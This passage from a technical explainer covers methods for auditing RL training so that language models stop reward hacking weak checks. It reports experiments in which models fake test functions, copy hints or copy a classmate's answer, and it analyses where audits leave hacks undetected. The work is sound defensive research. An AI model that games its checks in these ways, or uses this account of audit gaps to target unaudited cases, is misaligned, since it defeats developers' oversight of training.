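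The reward for caught hacks made a large difference in LeetCode. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, hacks made up 46% of answers in the last ten steps if a caught hack earned 0.5, but only 0.04% if it earned −2.5. Even auditing every pass didn't reliably stop hacking when a caught hack earned 0.5. Three such runs ended with 1%, 8% and 21% hacks, while three with the reflected penalty ended with none.

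### Why groups with few passes come first

A hack gains most when few other answers in its group pass. If $k$ of the $K$ answers in a group pass and the rest all earn $b$, each pass has an advantage of:

$$A_k = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

The formula uses a standard deviation that divides by $K - 1$ instead of $K$, as the software in these experiments does. The table applies it to groups of 16 in which every pass is a hack.

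| Passes in the group | Strong checks to audit it | Advantage of each hack | Total for all its hacks | Total after an audit with the reflected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 | +3.75 | −3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.68 | +6.71 | −6.71 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.97 | +7.75 | −7.75 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.56 | +6.71 | −6.71 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.25 | +3.75 | −3.75 |

The first and last groups push the policy towards hacking equally hard, but reversing the push takes one strong check in the first and 15 in the last. This leads to a simple method, which Li and colleagues call low-pass budgeted audits:

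1. Run the cheap check on every answer and count the passes in each group.
2. Set the budget as a fraction of all passes in the batch, such as one third.
3. Starting with the group that has the fewest passes, audit every pass in one group after another while the budget lasts.
4. When the next group is too large for what remains, audit it with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes.
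5. Give every caught hack the reflected penalty.

If five groups have 2, 3, 5, 10 and 12 passes, a budget of a quarter of these 32 is eight checks. The developer audits every pass in the first two groups, which uses five checks, and audits the third group with a probability of 3/5, which brings the expected total to eight.

Li and colleagues prove that this order minimizes the total advantage of hacks at a single training step, compared with other methods that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count alone and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that a strong check is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few. This assumption could fail if groups with few passes held mostly correct answers to hard problems and groups with many passes held mostly hacks. On about 1,000 prompts at each of several stages of training, the order was optimal or very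 nearly so.

### What happened in training

The LeetCode comparison used the reflected penalty throughout and a budget of 33% of passes.

| Audit plan | Hacks in the last ten steps | Strong checks over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 53% | 0 |
| Individual answers at random | 46%, 50% and 56% | About 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36%, 52% and 45% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.1%, 0% and 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

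Each audited plan had three runs. Prioritizing low-pass groups for audits removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps. It also used about half as many strong checks, because the budget is a share of passes and there were fewer passes once hacking had stopped. In the first five steps, 55% to 62% of its checks caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were chosen at random.

The difference carried over to problems outside the training set. There, models trained with random group audits hacked 49% to 62% of the time, up from about 15% at the start of training. Models trained with low-pass groups audited first hacked at most 0.3% of the time. Both sets of models correctly solved about the same share of these problems.

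In Countdown-Code, with a budget of 28%, auditing random groups again ended with 50% hacks, compared with 0.1% when low-pass groups were audited first. The model trained with low-pass groups audited first also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems. This comparison had only one run.

### Why random audits needed a higher rate

The random audits fell short of the deterrence threshold, the audit rate above which a hack earns less than an honest failure. Li and colleagues don't calculate it, but with their LeetCode rewards it is:

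$$\frac{a-b}{a-c} = \frac{3.5-0.5}{3.5-(-2.5)} = 50\%$$

At 33%, a hack still receives an average reward of about 1.52, compared with 0.5 for a failure. Hacking therefore still gave more reward on average than honest work on problems that the model solves less than 34% of the time.

This threshold is based on the assumptions that every pass is equally likely to be audited and that only average reward matters. Training responds to advantages, which differ between groups, so the success of low-pass audits with a 20% budget does not necessarily contradict the threshold.

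For example, suppose a batch consists of the five groups in the table above, with 40 hacks and a total advantage of +28.7. Random group audits with the reflected penalty reverse the push only in the audited groups, so the expected total becomes negative only when the audit rate exceeds 50%. If the audits start with the smallest groups instead, five checks reverse the push in the first two, which cancels the push from the last two. Auditing the middle group half the time adds four checks on average and brings the expected total to zero. In this invented batch, auditing the smallest groups first lowers the threshold from 50% of passes to 22.5%.

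Concentrating audits usually leaves some outputs where hacks go undetected, but here the unaudited groups are those where a hack is reinforced least. If all 16 answers to a prompt contain the same hack, they go unaudited, but every advantage is zero, so the hack isn't reinforced. The policy also generates each answer without information about how many of the other 15 will pass, so it can't easily limit its hacks to unaudited groups.

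### When the budget is too small or the audits start too late

With a 10% budget, low-pass audits failed in both LeetCode runs, which ended with 40% and 45% hacks. Two runs with a 20% budget ended with 0.1% and 0.3% hacks. The smaller budget saved hardly any strong checks, because hacking kept the number of passes high at 10% but not at 20%. One of the 10% runs used 801 strong checks, while the 20% runs used roughly 800 to 870.

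Li and colleagues tried two ways to reduce hacking with the 10% budget. Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by about three cut hacking to 0.04% in a single run. Raising the penalty to −11.5 cut it to 2%, but it rose to 10% by the end and reached 45% within ten more steps when they continued training. Dividing by the standard deviation limits how much a larger penalty can add. The multiplication avoids this limit because it comes after the division.

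When auditing starts may matter as much as the audit budget. The successful runs started from step 80 of a run without audits. One run that started from step 120 still had 31% hacking with a 20% budget. A likely reason is that hacks had by then spread into groups where almost every answer passed, which the method audits last. Li and colleagues saw this happen in the runs where caught hacks earned a reward of 0.5. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and groups with few passes no longer contained more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

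Before training begins, a developer could try to predict whether a plan will work by adding up the advantages of all hacks on a fixed set of prompts. A negative total suggests that hacking will disappear. The sign of the total was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 that Li and colleagues predicted in advance. The other three of those 16 ended between the cut-offs for success (under 2% hacks) and failure (at least 10%).

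The size of the total was less useful. A more elaborate rule audited parts of groups to make the total as negative as possible, but it did worse in training than the simple order, ending with 48% hacks instead of 31% in the late-start comparison. The prediction also required checking every pass, which took 5,250 strong checks on 1,000 Countdown-Code prompts, almost four times as many as a whole training run with low-pass audits. Li and colleagues haven't compared the prediction with a simpler rule, such as looking at the audit rate alone.

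### Reproducing a full audit from a random sample

Low-pass audits don't try to give each answer the reward it would get under a full audit. Inverse-probability weighting does, on average. If an audit has a 28% chance of selecting an answer, each correction counts 1/0.28 times. For an audit probability $p$, a caught hack gets:

$$a + \frac{c-a}{p}$$

In Countdown-Code, a pass gets a reward of 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8. With a 28% audit rate, a caught hack gets 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94, while an uncaught hack keeps 1.2. The average reward for a hack is therefore 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, the same as under a full audit.

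Dividing by the group's standard deviation upsets this balance. For example, if random audits catch one hack in a group of four hacks and four failures, that hack's large negative reward accounts for most of the standard deviation. Its advantage is therefore −2.42, while the three uncaught hacks still have +0.59 each. Averaged over all possible audit selections, a hack's advantage is +0.03, compared with −0.94 under a full audit. Increasing the penalty can't make up the difference, because the caught hack's advantage has a lower limit.

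Removing the division restores the balance. In Countdown-Code, weighted audits left a 19% hack rate with the division and under 1% without it.

Another solution is to correct the advantages instead of the rewards. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed this in a blog post in October 2026, which Li and colleagues describe. The developer audits a whole group with probability $q$, calculates each answer's advantage with and without the audit, and applies the difference divided by $q$:

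$$\hat{A} = A_{\text{cheap}} + \frac{Z}{q}\,(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{cheap}})$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if the developer audits the group and 0 otherwise. In the group of eight above, a hack's advantage is +0.94 without an audit and should be −0.94 after a full audit. With $q$ = 0.28, the advantage becomes −5.75 if the developer audits the group and stays at +0.94 if not. Its average is exactly −0.94, although no single update uses that value.

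### The cost of noise

The noise mattered in Countdown-Code. The methods below all reduced hacking to about 2% or less, but the models differed in how many new problems they solved.

| Method | Strong checks | Accuracy on new problems, compared with low-pass audits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass audits | About 1,400 | – |
| Audit of every pass | About 5,000 | From 2.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher |
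| Inverse-probability weighting for each answer | 1,225 to 1,355 | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Group correction, equal audit rates | About 1,400 | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Group correction, more audits in low-pass groups | 1,498 | 1.2 points lower |

The last row comes from one run and the others from three. The loss came from estimating the full audit's target with few, heavily weighted checks and from how the method distributed those checks. The target itself was not the cause, since the full audit did as well as low-pass audits. Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the noise causes the loss. Some models trained with the noisy corrections wrote answers that were too long to finish, but letting the models continue hardly improved accuracy.

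Auditing low-pass groups at a higher rate recovered most of the loss while leaving every group at least a 10% chance of an audit. This is attractive because no kind of answer is certain to avoid the strong check. However, the rates came from a preliminary sample in which the strong check examined all 5,250 passes, and the table does not count those checks.

In LeetCode, the group correction showed no clear loss of accuracy, but accuracy barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so this environment can't show whether the correction harms accuracy. Sakib and colleagues, who studied stored attempts instead of training a model, recommended more audits for groups with many passes because that makes the estimate less noisy. This is the opposite of auditing low-pass groups because they wanted an accurate estimate, while low-pass audits are meant to reduce hacking as much as possible per check.

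### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the reward alone and correct the training update. Their projected audit correction uses audits to estimate $h$, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would most quickly increase hacks. Subtracting $h$ from the update should reduce hacking, but it can also make correct answers rarer, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. So the method first removes the part of $h$ that would change the share of accepted answers:

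$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

Here $g$ is the direction that increases acceptance fastest. Subtracting $v$ from a small update doesn't change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so any resulting reduction in hacks must come with an equal increase in correct answers. The correction must also be strong enough to outweigh the reward's own push towards hacks.

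Moya and colleagues tested this on their digit-replacement task, in which the weak check looks only at the last pair of digits. Each prompt contained a hint with that pair right and the rest wrong, so a model could hack the check by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of a small model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter, which took only 72 audits per run on average.

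Most of the benefit came from the audits. Subtracting $h$ directly, without the projection, gave 98.4% correct with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of them. The projection mainly helped early on, with 85% correct after five rounds compared with 66% without it.

The method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code. The original version made the model collapse within one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer. Training with the adapted version ended with 65% hacks, compared with 15% for the same correction without the projection. The projected correction may have been too weak to outweigh the reward, which keeps reinforcing hacks at every step, whereas in the digit experiment the correction was always at least as large as the ordinary update. The adapted version isn't the method that Moya and colleagues analyzed, so its failure doesn't contradict their theory,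 but it shows that success on the digit task may not carry over.

### An experiment in which 5% was enough

Random checks worked much better in an arithmetic experiment in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026). A half-billion-parameter model solved short calculations, and each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from an estimate of whether the model's answer was right, and half came from agreeing with the classmate. A program could check whether the answer was actually right.

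| Training reward | Answers checked by the program | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward only | None | 31.8% |
| True result replaces the cheap reward when checked | 5% | 32.0% |
| Same replacement | 20% | 44.8% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 5% | 97.5% |
| Doubly robust estimate | 5% | 96.5% |
| Doubly robust estimate, recalibrated | 5% | 98.1% |
| True result only | 100% | 98.2% |

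Under the cheap reward, the model copied the classmate almost every time. Simply replacing the reward on 5% of answers made almost no difference, for the same reason that rare audits without a penalty fail. A wrong copied answer earned about 0.96 when unchecked and 0 when checked, an average of about 0.91. A correct answer that disagreed with the classmate earned at most 0.5 when unchecked and 1 when checked, an average of at most 0.525. By a rough calculation from Wang's figures, the program would have had to check about 32% of answers before the correct answer earned more reward than the wrong copied one.

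The doubly robust estimate starts with a prediction $g$ of the true result $Y$. When the program checks the answer, the method adds the prediction's error, divided by the checking rate $\rho$:

$$R = g + \frac{V}{\rho}\,(Y-g)$$

$V$ is 1 if the program checks the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 0.9 for an answer that is wrong. With a 5% rate, the reward is 0.9 if unchecked and 0.9 − 18 = −17.1 if checked, which averages to exactly zero. A bad prediction therefore doesn't bias the average. A good one reduces noise, because the variance of the reward is:

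$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right)(Y-g)^2$$

For a correct answer with a prediction of 0.9, the variance is 0.19. Inverse-probability weighting, which is the same formula with $g$ set to zero, gives a variance of 19. The recalibrated version kept updating its predictions with earlier results and checked answers more often where its errors were larger.

Better predictions sped up learning more than they improved final accuracy. Averaged over the whole run, accuracy was 90.1% with inverse-probability weighting, 94.9% with the recalibrated estimate and 96.7% with full checking. The predictions also required 4,096 true labels before training started. Including these, the recalibrated method used 5,384 labels, while inverse-probability weighting reached almost the same final accuracy with 1,288.

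### Why the same idea cost accuracy in one task and not the other

Noise did lasting harm in Countdown-Code but not in arithmetic, and the size of the corrections can't explain the difference. Wang's method multiplied corrections by 20 in arithmetic, while the Countdown-Code runs multiplied them by about 3.6. Division by the standard deviation can't explain it either, because neither Wang's training method nor the weighted audits in Countdown-Code used it.

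The amount of training is a more plausible reason. Wang's runs lasted 200 steps and used 25,600 answers, compared with 40 steps and 10,240 answers in Countdown-Code. Noise slowed learning in Wang's arithmetic task too, but the runs were long enough for the model to catch up. The arithmetic was also easier. The model got about 80% right before training, and nearly all methods with properly weighted checks ended near 98%, which leaves little room for differences. Countdown-Code models solved roughly half of the new problems or fewer. Wang's training also penalized moving far from the starting model, while the Countdown-Code runs did not.

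These explanations are untested. No experiment has compared low-pass audits with doubly robust estimates on the same task, so it is unclear which is better. The Countdown-Code results favor low-pass audits for a short repair of a model that already hacks. For a long run with a good predictor of correctness, random checks look adequate based on the arithmetic results, and they also cover every kind of answer.

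Wang also found that some tasks call for checking intermediate facts instead of final results. In one set of tests, a language model read a log of sensor reports and had to combine clues about two hidden events to choose correctly. Checking only the final choice taught it little, because whether that choice was right depended on the combination of both events. When Wang used part of the budget to reveal the events during training, the model learned 8 of 10 tasks, compared with 2 of 10 when a similar total budget went only to checking final choices. Wang designed these tasks so that no single clue revealed anything about the outcome, which makes the gain larger than it would be on most real tasks.

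### Putting each check where it changes the most

Pass counts are only a rough guide to where a strong check will change the update. Li and colleagues describe a method called CARE that instead looks for answers where the true label would change the advantage most. They tested an idealized version in Countdown-Code, with the true labels available in advance. It matched low-pass audits on hacking and accuracy with 648 strong checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups where a check would have changed nothing. A real developer would have to predict those groups, so this result indicates the potential savings from better selection rather than CARE's actual performance. Adaptive allocation of checks also did better in simulations of long-running AI agents, but these are weak evidence about real training.

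A strong check on one answer can also help judge others. When a program fails a test, *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses that test on other attempts at the same task. An AI agent reads a program that passed a benchmark's tests, looks for requirements in the request that the program may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. It keeps a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes. A second agent then confirms that the request demands the behavior tested.

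Doing this for all 4,487 passing programs from five benchmarks showed that 34.4% violated a requirement. In a cheaper version, the agent examines a few randomly chosen programs per task, and if one fails a test, the agent runs that test on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the faulty programs at 15.4% of the cost. Writing extra tests without looking at any of the programs found only 13.4%, since many faults depend on how a particular program works.

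GRPO already produces many attempts at each task, so reusing tests would suit it well. From the costs Yao and colleagues report, a full examination works out at roughly $9 per program, compared with about $1.40 with reuse. With 128 passes per training step, full examinations would cost about $1,150 per step, and reuse would reduce that to about $180.

But the reused tests were much less reliable. The full examination confirmed only 49.2% of their rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague requests, where a test requires something that the request only implied. Nobody has yet used these tests as a training reward. A developer who tried could run a full examination whenever a program failed one of them, and apply the penalty only if the examination confirmed the fault.

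### When the strong check is wrong

Penalties make the strong check's mistakes more harmful, and low-pass audits concentrate those mistakes on hard problems. Suppose only one of 16 answers passes, and it is correct. Its advantage is +3.75, one of the strongest training signals the policy can get. If the strong check wrongly rejects it, the reflected penalty changes the advantage to −3.75, and training discourages the only correct answer. A milder penalty doesn't help here, because any reward below that of a failure gives nearly the same advantage after dividing by the standard deviation. Without a penalty, the policy would just learn nothing from the group.

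Missed hacks cause the opposite problem. Suppose a group has two different hacks and 14 honest failures, and the strong check catches only one of the hacks. Each hack has an advantage of +2.56 before the audit. Afterwards, the caught hack has −2.74 and the missed one has +2.74. The audit slightly increases the reinforcement of the missed hack and discourages the other, so continued training would favor hacks that the strong check can't detect. Li and colleagues warn of this but didn't test it, because they treated their strong checks as reliable.

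Real test suites do have such blind spots. DeepSWE uses handwritten tests specifically to avoid weak ones, yet Yao and colleagues found violations in 43.5% of the programs that passed, compared with 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified. A developer who used such a suite as the strong check would be running audits that approve many faulty programs.

The LeetCode experiment contains a milder example. The real test suite counts a program as correct if it solves the problem, even if the program also includes a fake test function. Under random group audits, 33% to 42% of all answers in the last ten steps were correct but included a fake test, and rewarding them reinforced the habit of faking tests. This hardly mattered on the easiest third of new problems, where only 2% of answers were hacks. On the hardest third, the model included fake tests about as often, but only 60% of its answers solved the problem,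 compared with 97% on the easiest third, and 32% were hacks. Answers with fake tests had passed the strong check on easy problems, but the same behavior became cheating on hard ones. Low-pass audits removed both the fake tests in correct answers and the hacks.

Auditing more answers with the same strong check can't reveal its systematic errors, for the same reason that a weaker check's records can't reveal the hacks it accepts. A developer therefore needs to send some answers that pass the strong check to a more reliable one, such as review by a human expert. That review should also include a sample of rejected answers from groups where few answers pass, since a wrong rejection does the most damage in those groups.

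Some strong checks should also go to randomly chosen passes. Li and colleagues ran the strong check on every answer, purely for measurement, which let them see that low-pass audits worked. A developer with a limited budget wouldn't have that information, and hacks could build up unexamined in groups with many passes. Twenty random audits per step would total 800 over a 40-step run, enough to estimate the average share of hacks among all passes to within about three or four percentage points.
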